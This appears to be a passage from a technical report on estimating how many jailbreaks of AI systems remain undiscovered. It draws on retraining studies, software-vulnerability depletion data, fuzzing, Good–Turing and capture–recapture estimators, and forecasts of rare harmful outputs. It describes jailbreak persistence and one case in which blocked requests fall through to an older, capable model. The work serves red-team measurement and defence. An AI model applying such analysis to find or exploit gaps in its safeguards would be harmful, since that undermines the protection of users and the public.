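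How well a 99% block rate protects against repeated attempts depends on how the failures are distributed. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a persistent attacker would soon succeed. If the failures all came from a few unusual requests, most attackers would never get through. The experiments with repeated attempts suggest that the second case is closer to the truth, since chances of success differ so much between requests.

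The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The extra flags are a hint that the repair covers more than the one reported method, and so may have removed some similar jailbreaks, but a classifier can block more harmless work without blocking more attacks. The US government's testers at CAISI examined both versions and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but Anthropic reports no search times to compare.

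The repair probably made little difference to what an attacker could obtain, whatever its effect on the discovery rate. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could write the same exploit demonstration.

### Training the same model again

Retraining is the repair most likely to make attackers restart their search. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how useful an attacker's old list of jailbreaks remains after a model is retrained.

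The study used 25 collections of pretraining data, the text from which a language model first learns. For each collection, it included three models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the model's initial numbers and the order in which it sees the text. Two copies of each model then received the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. This produced 150 models with about a billion parameters each. Every model responded to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a classifier judged whether it had refused.

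| What differs between two models | Correlation between their success rates, prompt by prompt | Chance that a prompt reliable on one is also reliable on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the safety examples | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Pretraining run (same data) | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Pretraining run and data | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A prompt counts as reliable here if it worked at least nine times in ten. Chang and colleagues also compared 91 attack templates. The most effective template on one model remained the most effective in 67% of pairs after a second round of safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. Repeating a run with its original seed on different hardware produced models only slightly more similar to the original than using a new seed did.

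So a developer who pretrained a model again on the same data would get a partly different set of weaknesses without changing anything on purpose. But an attacker with a list of prompts that worked on the old model would still start well ahead of someone with no list. The most effective tenth of prompts on one model worked only about 7% less often on another model pretrained on the same data.

Chance affects how often a model breaks as well as which prompts break it. Among these models, the pretraining run accounted for about a third of the variation in average success rates, even after allowing for the choice of data. A newly trained version could therefore be easier or harder to jailbreak than the old one by chance alone. If finding a jailbreak takes more or less time after retraining, that is weak evidence about the developer's skill at repair.

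Developers usually repair a system by keeping the pretrained model and adding safety examples or a classifier. The correlation of 0.984 was between two versions that had learned from the same safety examples in a different order. A targeted repair adds new examples, so the correlation doesn't show that such repairs change almost nothing.

The models were also small and had no separate classifiers, and attacks on them often succeeded. The average success rate was 53% according to the automated judge, but a check against human labels lowered that estimate to 28%. The overlap between versions could be quite different on a heavily guarded system, where a successful attack may take days of work.

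### When falling chances still lead to a repair

A falling discovery rate might seem to mean that some jailbreaks will escape repair for ever. Majumdar and Chavan prove that this need not happen. They assume that the developer effectively blocks every reported attack before the next round of testing, and that no later update undoes the protection. For one particular attack, let q_t be a lower limit on the chance that testers find it in round t, given that it is still there and whatever has happened so far. The chance that it survives n rounds is then at most

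(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_n) ≤ exp(−(q₁ + q₂ + … + q_n)).

If the sum in the exponent grows without limit, the right-hand side goes to zero, so the developer will eventually repair the attack with probability 1. This holds even if the chances fall from round to round, provided they fall slowly enough that the sum still grows without limit.

For example, if the chance of discovery is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, these fractions add up to infinity. The chance that the attack survives n rounds is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which equals 1/(n + 1), or about 0.1% after 1,000 rounds. If each fraction is squared, the chances of discovery become 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Their sum is finite, and the chance of survival never drops below one half, so testers who miss the attack in the early rounds will probably never find it.

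In the example where an attack is certain to be repaired eventually, the average number of rounds until it is found is still infinite, because the survival chances 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to infinity. Half of such attacks are found in the first round, but a few last so long that they dominate the average.

The guarantee also applies to each attack separately. New tools and longer conversations create new attacks, and Majumdar and Chavan show that if the list of attacks grows forever, every attack can eventually stop working for good even though some attack works on every date. The guarantee therefore offers little protection against an attacker who needs only one working attack.

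The assumption that repairs always work matters least if it fails. If each repair works only half the time, the chance of removing an attack in a round is half the chance of finding it. When the chance of finding it is constant, this doubles the average wait for removal. The assumption that protection lasts is more doubtful. When OpenAI tested refusals of the most dangerous biology requests without its other safeguards, the share of acceptable answers fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a red team never thinks of some family of methods, q_t is zero for that family in every round, so more rounds will not help.

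A steady supply of new weaknesses can make discovery memoryless in the long run. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) model a system in which vulnerabilities appear at random at a constant average rate, and the defender finds each one after an exponentially distributed wait. The rate of finds eventually settles at the same constant rate as the arrivals. Suppose that one new jailbreak appears each week and takes ten weeks to find on average. Testers will find one a week, and about ten will be undiscovered at any time. If better testers cut the average wait to five weeks, they will halve the number undiscovered, but after a brief rise they will again find one a week. The long-run rate of finds therefore doesn't show the improvement.

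### Two studies of operating systems

Software engineers have repaired security flaws, or vulnerabilities, for decades, so they have much longer records than AI developers. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla used one of these records to ask whether repairs were reducing the number of vulnerabilities left to find. If repairs hardly reduce that number, an attacker is unlikely to rediscover any particular vulnerability, and publishing it along with its repair may mostly help attackers target users who haven't yet installed the repair.

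Rescorla used data from ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, as of May 2003 to examine four operating systems release by release. The half-lives in the table come from the exponential curves Rescorla fitted, and each is the time in which the rate of discovery would fall by half.

| Release | Vulnerabilities | Half-life of the rate of finds | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | 111 | no curve could be fitted | – |
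| Solaris 2.5.1 | 106 | 8.4 years | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | 39 | 2.1 years | 0.29 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | 51 | 1.7 years | 0.33 |

None of the declines is statistically significant, and Laplace tests showed a significant fall only at the very end of each series, where the data were least complete. Rescorla also grouped vulnerabilities from many programs by the year they first appeared. Of the four groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

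The study also could not rule out a fairly rapid decline. For FreeBSD and Red Hat, the best-fitting curves have the discovery rate halving about every two years, but with around 50 finds or fewer, the uncertainty is too large to distinguish this from no decline. The study is often used as a warning against assuming depletion, and it is a good one, but it is not evidence that there was no depletion.

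Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* with a more careful record of a single system. They followed OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security, for seven and a half years from May 1998. ICAT did not reliably show when a vulnerability had entered a program, so they dated each one by checking old versions of the code by hand. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported during those years, 62% were already in the version the study started with.

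For these original vulnerabilities, the number of reports fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. At a constant rate, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 0.2% of the time. The Laplace test also showed a decline, but the decline did not become significant until the end of the sixth year. Ozment and Schechter then tried seven models of software reliability, and only one fitted and predicted acceptably. That model estimated that the rate fell from 0.051 reports a day at the start to 0.024 at the end, and that people had found about 68% of the original vulnerabilities.

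The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. OpenBSD had better data and unusually security-minded developers, and a halving over seven years would have been hard to detect in most of Rescorla's series. Neither study could measure how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities. If interest in old code faded, reports would have declined even without depletion. Ozment and Schechter also note that they sometimes had to count a bundle of repairs as one vulnerability, which may have made the supply look more depleted than it was.

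Later work also found a decline, but it does not support a simple explanation. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of the web browser Firefox. They found that both became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. In *Software Security Economics* (2012), Neuhaus and Plattner studied repairs in three other projects, including the browser maker Mozilla, for which they had 292 vulnerability reports. At Mozilla, the number of people making security repairs rose and fell in proportion to the number of repairs. A falling repair rate could therefore reflect fewer people making repairs as easily as fewer vulnerabilities to repair.

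### Bounties and automated testing

Bug bounties resemble jailbreak campaigns more closely, because outsiders choose where to search and the developer pays for what they find. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, analysed 35 public bounties on HackerOne. Most began with a burst of finds within weeks of launch. After that, the typical rate of finds fell as t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch, so it dropped by about 60% with each tenfold increase in time. Programmes varied, and Twitter's rate stayed almost constant.

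If a rate keeps falling as t^(−0.4), the total number of finds grows as t^0.6 without limit, so the curve can't be used to estimate how many bugs remain. New bounties also drew researchers away from old ones, so the fall may not come from the software. Maillart and colleagues also found that each researcher could expect to discover only a limited number of bugs in a programme, while the total found grew faster than the number of researchers. They recommend moving researchers between programmes. This suggests inviting new people when finds slow in a jailbreak bounty, before taking the slowdown as a sign of safety.

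Automated testing removes most of the uncertainty about effort. In fuzzing, a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program and watches for crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two widely used fuzzers on almost 300 programs, for more than four years of processor time in total. They simulated additional machines by scaling down the times in these recorded runs, which assumes that machines can share their work without overhead.

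Fuzzers running on twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time. But finding more bugs in the same time took exponentially more machines. If each further bug requires twice as many machines, ten further bugs require 1,024 times as many. The number of bugs found grows with the logarithm of total effort, so the discovery rate falls in inverse proportion to the effort so far. After 1,000 hours, a search finds bugs at a tenth of the rate it did after 100 hours.

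Nobody fixed any bugs during these runs. The discovery rate fell because the fuzzers found the easy bugs first and the count included only new ones, so a red team that keeps a list of distinct finds should expect its discovery rate to fall even if the developer fixes nothing.

The results also give a reason to repair whatever testers find. Böhme and Falk conclude that an attacker with the same fuzzer can rediscover known bugs with little computation but needs far more to find unknown ones. Repairing the known bugs removes those such an attacker would reach first, even if many others remain. The argument is weaker against attackers who search differently, since a bug that is hard for one method to find may be easy for another.

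### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A software patch usually changes only a few lines of a program. In the last version of OpenBSD that Ozment and Schechter studied, at least 61% of the code was unchanged since the first. A search that continued for years could therefore keep finding vulnerabilities from the same original set. Retraining can alter a model's response to any request, including requests unrelated to the repair, so two versions of a model may have less in common than two versions of an operating system.

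Software faults are also easier to count than jailbreaks, although Ozment and Schechter still had to decide when related flaws were one vulnerability. It is less clear whether a jailbreak is a new method or a variant, and a method may work only once in a hundred tries. A repair that lowers a method's success rate from 50% to 0.5% removes the method under some definitions but not others.

A good software patch closes a vulnerability without removing anything honest users need. But a safety classifier that blocks more attacks usually blocks more legitimate work as well, as Fable 5's replacement did. This tradeoff limits how many families of jailbreaks a developer can practically remove.

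Rescorla stressed how slowly people install software patches, which leaves machines exposed for months after a repair exists. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers avoids this delay, since it can repair the model for every user at once. It loses that advantage if it publishes the model's weights, because it cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

Time may be the biggest obstacle to applying the software results to AI models. The decline in the rate of finds in OpenBSD took six years to become statistically significant. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 less than three months after it released Fable 5, and at OpenBSD's pace the rate would fall by only 2 or 3% in that time. Red teams search more intensively than the volunteers who reported flaws in OpenBSD, so a decline could be faster. But detecting even a halving of the rate requires dozens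 of finds, and developers now replace a model before anyone has reported that many distinct universal jailbreaks of it.

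## Estimates from repeated finds and extreme scores instead of search time

Besides search times, a red team may have records of how often testers found the same jailbreak again and how close failed attempts came to succeeding. Analysts can use both to estimate what a search has missed, even if the rate of finds per hour changed during the search. However, these estimates require independent draws from the population that matters, and searches for jailbreaks rarely meet that condition.

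### Kinds found only once

Suppose a red team collects 40 reports of working jailbreaks, sorts them by method and ends up with 20 kinds.

| Times the team found each kind | Number of kinds | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 12 | 12 |
| Twice | 4 | 8 |
| Five times | 4 | 20 |

The unseen probability is the chance that the next find is of a kind not found before. The Good–Turing estimate of it, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

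unseen probability ≈ s/n,

where s is the number of kinds found exactly once and n is the number of finds. Here it is 12/40, or 30%.

We can see why this works by setting aside each report in turn and checking whether the other 39 include its kind. For 12 of the 40, they don't. Each of those 12, or 30%, would have been new to a team that had seen only the other 39. The next report should be new about as often if it comes from the same population. The calculation doesn't use the search hours or the order of the finds.

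The 30% is a chance per find, not per hour. If the 40 reports took 400 hours, the team made 0.1 finds per hour, and 30% of that is 0.03 new kinds per hour. The standard error of the 30% estimate is about √(s + 2d)/n, where d is the number of kinds found exactly twice. Here that is √20/40, or 0.11, so the true probability is plausibly between 8% and 52%.

The estimate doesn't work if the log deletes duplicates. The log would then keep one entry for each of the 20 kinds, so s/n would be 20/20, or 100%. Any log without duplicates gives 100%, whether the team has found nearly all the jailbreaks or hardly any. Bounties that pay only for novel jailbreaks, as Anthropic's does, have a similar problem, because people have little reason to report a method somebody else has already reported.

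The estimate is also useless when there are few finds. A single find gives 1/1, or 100%, and a search with no finds gives 0/0. If a search finds two kinds of jailbreak twice each, the estimate is zero, which would mean nothing is left to find. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) warns that a small sample can wrongly appear complete in this way, and recommends enlarging it.

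### A lower limit on the number of unseen kinds

An unseen probability of 30% could belong to a few dozen kinds of jailbreak or to thousands of very rare ones. The statistician Anne Chao derived a lower limit on the number:

unseen kinds ≥ s²/(2d), approximately.

In the example, that is 12²/(2 × 4) = 18, so the team has found 20 of at least 38 kinds, or about half at most. The next report still has a 70% chance of being of a kind the team has already found, because those are the common ones.

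The formula comes from the chances of finding a kind zero, one and two times. If a team would find a certain kind λ times on average, those chances are about exp(−λ), λ exp(−λ) and λ² exp(−λ)/2. Squaring the chance of one find and dividing by twice the chance of two gives exp(−λ), the chance of no finds. So if every kind has the same λ, s²/(2d) is close to the number of unseen kinds on average. If some kinds are much rarer than others, the true number is higher, because very rare kinds add to the unseen total but are seldom found even once. So *Knowing when to stop* (2025), which uses the formula to judge how complete a catalogue of Gregorian chant is, treats the result as the minimum expected number of unseen items.

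The result depends heavily on how the team sorts its reports. If a reviewer decides that two of the kinds found once are variants of one method, s falls to 10 and d rises to 5, so the limit falls from 18 to 10. If no kind appeared exactly twice, the formula would divide by zero. *CONSIGN* (2025), a paper on image segmentation, gives the usual replacement, s(s − 1)/(2(d + 1)), which is 66 for 12 kinds found once and none found twice.

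### The overlap between two teams

Capture–recapture uses two separate searches of the same system. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that software engineers have long used the overlap between independent inspectors' findings in the same way to estimate how many faults a program contains.

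Suppose team A finds 12 kinds of jailbreak, team B finds 10, and four kinds are on both lists. B found a third of A's kinds. If B was just as likely to find the kinds that A missed, then B's 10 kinds are a third of the total:

total kinds ≈ 12 × 10/4 = 30.

The teams have found 18 kinds between them, which leaves 12. Chance alone makes this number uncertain. With 30 kinds in total, an overlap of anything from two to six would be unsurprising, but an overlap of two would give an estimated total of 60, and an overlap of six would give 20.

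Unequal difficulty causes a larger error. Suppose a system has six easy kinds that every team finds and 40 hard ones that each team has a 10% chance of finding. Each team finds about 10 kinds, and two teams have 6.4 in common on average. The formula then gives an estimate of 16, but the system has 46. The estimate would also be too low if the teams had learned their methods from the same sources, because their finds would overlap too much, and too high if they had divided the work between them.

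### A limit that holds only on average

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas propose s/n as a measure of the risk to users when a developer releases a program. They treat each report from a beta test, in which volunteers try software before its release, as a draw from the population of users. s/n then estimates the chance that the next user meets a defect that no tester reported. They call it a "conservative upper bound" because it counts every defect reported once towards the unseen risk, including ordinary defects that happened to appear only once.

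The estimate s/n slightly overstates the unseen probability. As setting one report aside suggests, the average of s/n equals the unseen probability after n − 1 reports rather than n. A simulation of a program with 20 equally common defects confirmed the direction of the error.

| Reports | Average of s/n | Average true probability | Samples in which s/n was at least the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
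| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

With 25 reports, the supposed upper bound s/n was too low in 47% of samples, whereas a 95% limit such as 3/T should be too low at most 5% of the time. So s/n is an upper bound on average, but a developer, who has only one sample, can't rely on it.

The 89% in the last row overstates how reliable the estimate is. In about 89% of samples of 100 reports, all 20 defects had already appeared, so the true probability was zero and no estimate could be too low. In the other 11%, at least one defect was missing, so the true probability was at least 5%. For s/n to reach 5%, at least five defects would have to appear exactly once, but on average only 0.63 did. The estimate must therefore have been too low in nearly every sample that missed a defect.

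Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that s/n is noisy and suggest adding a margin for sampling error. In the campaign with 40 reports, a 95% margin would raise the 30% estimate to about 48%.

They also rule out public bug archives as a data source, because people report most defects only once, however many users run into them. They recommend automatically recording how many users each defect affects. The equivalent for jailbreaks would be a count of every time someone got past the safeguards, but that count would also miss jailbreaks that escape the developer's monitoring.

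### Species discovery in automated testing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) had already applied the same estimate to fuzzing, the testing of programs with generated inputs. Böhme treats each input as an animal caught by an ecologist, and the path it takes through the code as the animal's species. In one example, the fuzzer AFL tested an image-processing library for a week.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
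|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths that exactly one input had taken | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 0.000007 | 0.0000008 |
| Estimated wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

AFL found nearly 5,000 paths in the first 12 hours and only about 150 in the next 12, yet the time since the last find was shorter at the second reading, as if discovery had sped up. Böhme reports that this measure is very unreliable and often changes several times a minute, by a factor of up to 10,000. The number of paths taken once is steadier because it draws on the whole campaign rather than one gap.

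Böhme could estimate the remaining risk even though AFL had found no crashes, because an input that revealed a new crash would also count as a new species. The chance of a new species is therefore an upper limit on the chance of a new crash. A red team that had found no jailbreaks could use the same approach if it could classify all its attempts, including failures, so that any jailbreak would count as a new kind.

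The 3/n rule would put the limit on crashes about 150 times lower, at 0.00000005 per input. But the rule assumes a constant chance of a crash. AFL's chance changes during the search because it keeps the inputs that reach new code and builds further inputs from them.

Chao's formula was less steady in this campaign. Its estimate of the total fell from about 6,400 paths after 12 hours to about 5,200 after 24 hours. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and new ones had become rare. So the 24-hour estimate was too low, and the 12-hour estimate was probably too high, even though the formula is meant to give a lower limit.

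Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that a fuzzer's probabilities reflect how the fuzzer generates inputs, which may have little to do with how people use the software. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats the estimate as the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the tester missed, provided the attacker has no more resources than the tester and no better fuzzer. Attackers of a public AI model may not meet that condition.

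### Forecasts from failed attempts

Even when a search finds no jailbreaks, its failed attempts can be informative. A language model that refuses a query 999,999 times in a million still has a measurable chance of answering it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this chance for each query in a small set, then used the highest values to forecast the chance for the worst query in a much larger set.

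Let Q(n) be the success probability that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that −log Q(n) follows a power law, so every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. For example, suppose Q is 10⁻⁹ for 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ for 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 9 to 6, a factor of two thirds, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴ for 10,000 queries and about 0.002 for 100,000. An attacker repeating a query with that last probability might get a forbidden answer within a few hundred tries, while the best of the first 1,000 queries would have taken about a million.

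Extreme-value theory partly supports this assumption. For many distributions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution. They fit it to the ten highest scores, so a few unusual queries can change the forecast a lot.

To test the method, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured how likely each of four models was to respond to each query with a specific harmful sentence. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or about 250-fold.

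The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the fiftyfold average error covers the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. For the worst of 10,000 queries, the average error fell from about 140-fold with 100 test queries to 19-fold with 1,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the simpler method's were too low 72% of the time.

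In a smaller experiment closer to ordinary jailbreaking, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted the answers that contained a key piece of harmful information. Forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and they were right 75% of the time about whether its success chance would exceed one half.

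These tests all drew the small and large sets from the same source. Jones and colleagues write that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model, which the forecasts don't allow for. A public model also receives billions of queries, compared with 90,000 in the test, so the forecast would have to extend much further than anyone has checked.

### Learning, sharing and repairs

At least in fuzzing, the estimates are too low when the attacker learns from earlier finds. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk for such a fuzzer, because its chance of finding a particular error rises over time. A campaign planned from those estimates might have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum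 Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier evaluations also found that estimates of the total a fuzzer can reach were too low, and proposes comparing fuzzers with and without feedback to see whether learning is the cause.

An attack program that trains on its own successes can also get stuck on its early finds. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models AI systems that generate candidates, keep the ones that pass a check and retrain on them. Unless something holds it near its starting point, such a system may never reach other candidates that it could have found at first. If this happened to a red-teaming program, its latest batch would repeat the same few jailbreaks. Few kinds would appear only once, so s/n would be close to zero however many jailbreaks remained. *NOVA* therefore treats Good–Turing as a measure of variety within one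 batch, not of what the whole search has yet to discover.

Sharing techniques distorts the counts directly. Suppose one of the 12 kinds that the red team found only once is posted on an online forum, and ten more people copy it and report it. Then s falls to 11 and n rises to 50, so the estimate drops from 30% to 22% without any new discovery.

New kinds that arrive together have the opposite effect. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth test of a program enters a large, rarely used section of code. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and s/n becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one such element, which gives 3/100. On real programs, this cut the median error to a fifth. A red team could count the testers who found something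 no one else did, so that one person who reports eight related methods counts once.

Blocking known kinds of jailbreak raises the chance that the next find is new, because fewer known kinds remain to be found again. If the developer blocks the four kinds that account for 20 of the 40 reports, that removes half of the original probability. The unseen kinds then account for 30% out of the remaining 50%, so the chance of a new kind rises to 60%. If the developer blocks all 20 known kinds perfectly, it rises to 100%. Neither increase means the system has become easier to jailbreak. The rate of new kinds per hour would stay at 0.03 if attackers kept searching as before, and would rise if those who had relied on the blocked methods started looking for others.

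A red team can check for some of these problems by regrouping its data. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes calculating the same estimate from blocks of different lengths, such as 15 minutes and an hour. If the method is reliable, the block length should make little difference. A red team could compare daily and weekly blocks. But agreement would not prove that the testers resemble the attackers, because no analysis of the testers' finds alone could show that.

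### The nearest work on jailbreaks

No one appears to have published an estimate of unseen jailbreaks using Good–Turing, Chao's formula or capture–recapture. The 113 reports that Sharma and colleagues received would suit such an estimate if someone sorted them by jailbreak method and counted the methods that appeared only once.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) come closest in *AI Security Leaderboard*, which corrects FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of a jailbreak for near-duplicates. They built jailbreaks by combining 67 known techniques. They measure the overlap between two jailbreaks by dividing the number of techniques both use by the number either uses, leaving out techniques that every candidate uses. From these overlaps, they calculate how many fully distinct jailbreaks the successful ones amount to. If ten equally reliable jailbreaks each overlap by one third with every other,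 they count as 100/(10 + 90/3), or 2.5. Counting 2.5 jailbreaks instead of ten raises the estimated cost of finding one fourfold. The correction doesn't estimate how many jailbreaks the search missed.

Their results also suggest that separate searches for jailbreaks may overlap heavily. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. Across ten pairings of model and subject, the success rates of the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.93, so both sets did best against mostly the same pairings. This is partly because both drew on the same 67 techniques, but red teams that read the same public sources would share techniques too. Capture–recapture would then underestimate the total number of jailbreaks.

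The study also shows how much any count depends on the definition of a kind. The techniques can form more than 100 million variants. Of the 1,000 random ones, 63 were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, meaning they succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one subject. If those 1,000 were a uniform sample, this pool alone would contain over six million universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5. Grouping them by the core technique that carries the harmful request would give at most 23 kinds, because the pool contains only 23 such techniques.
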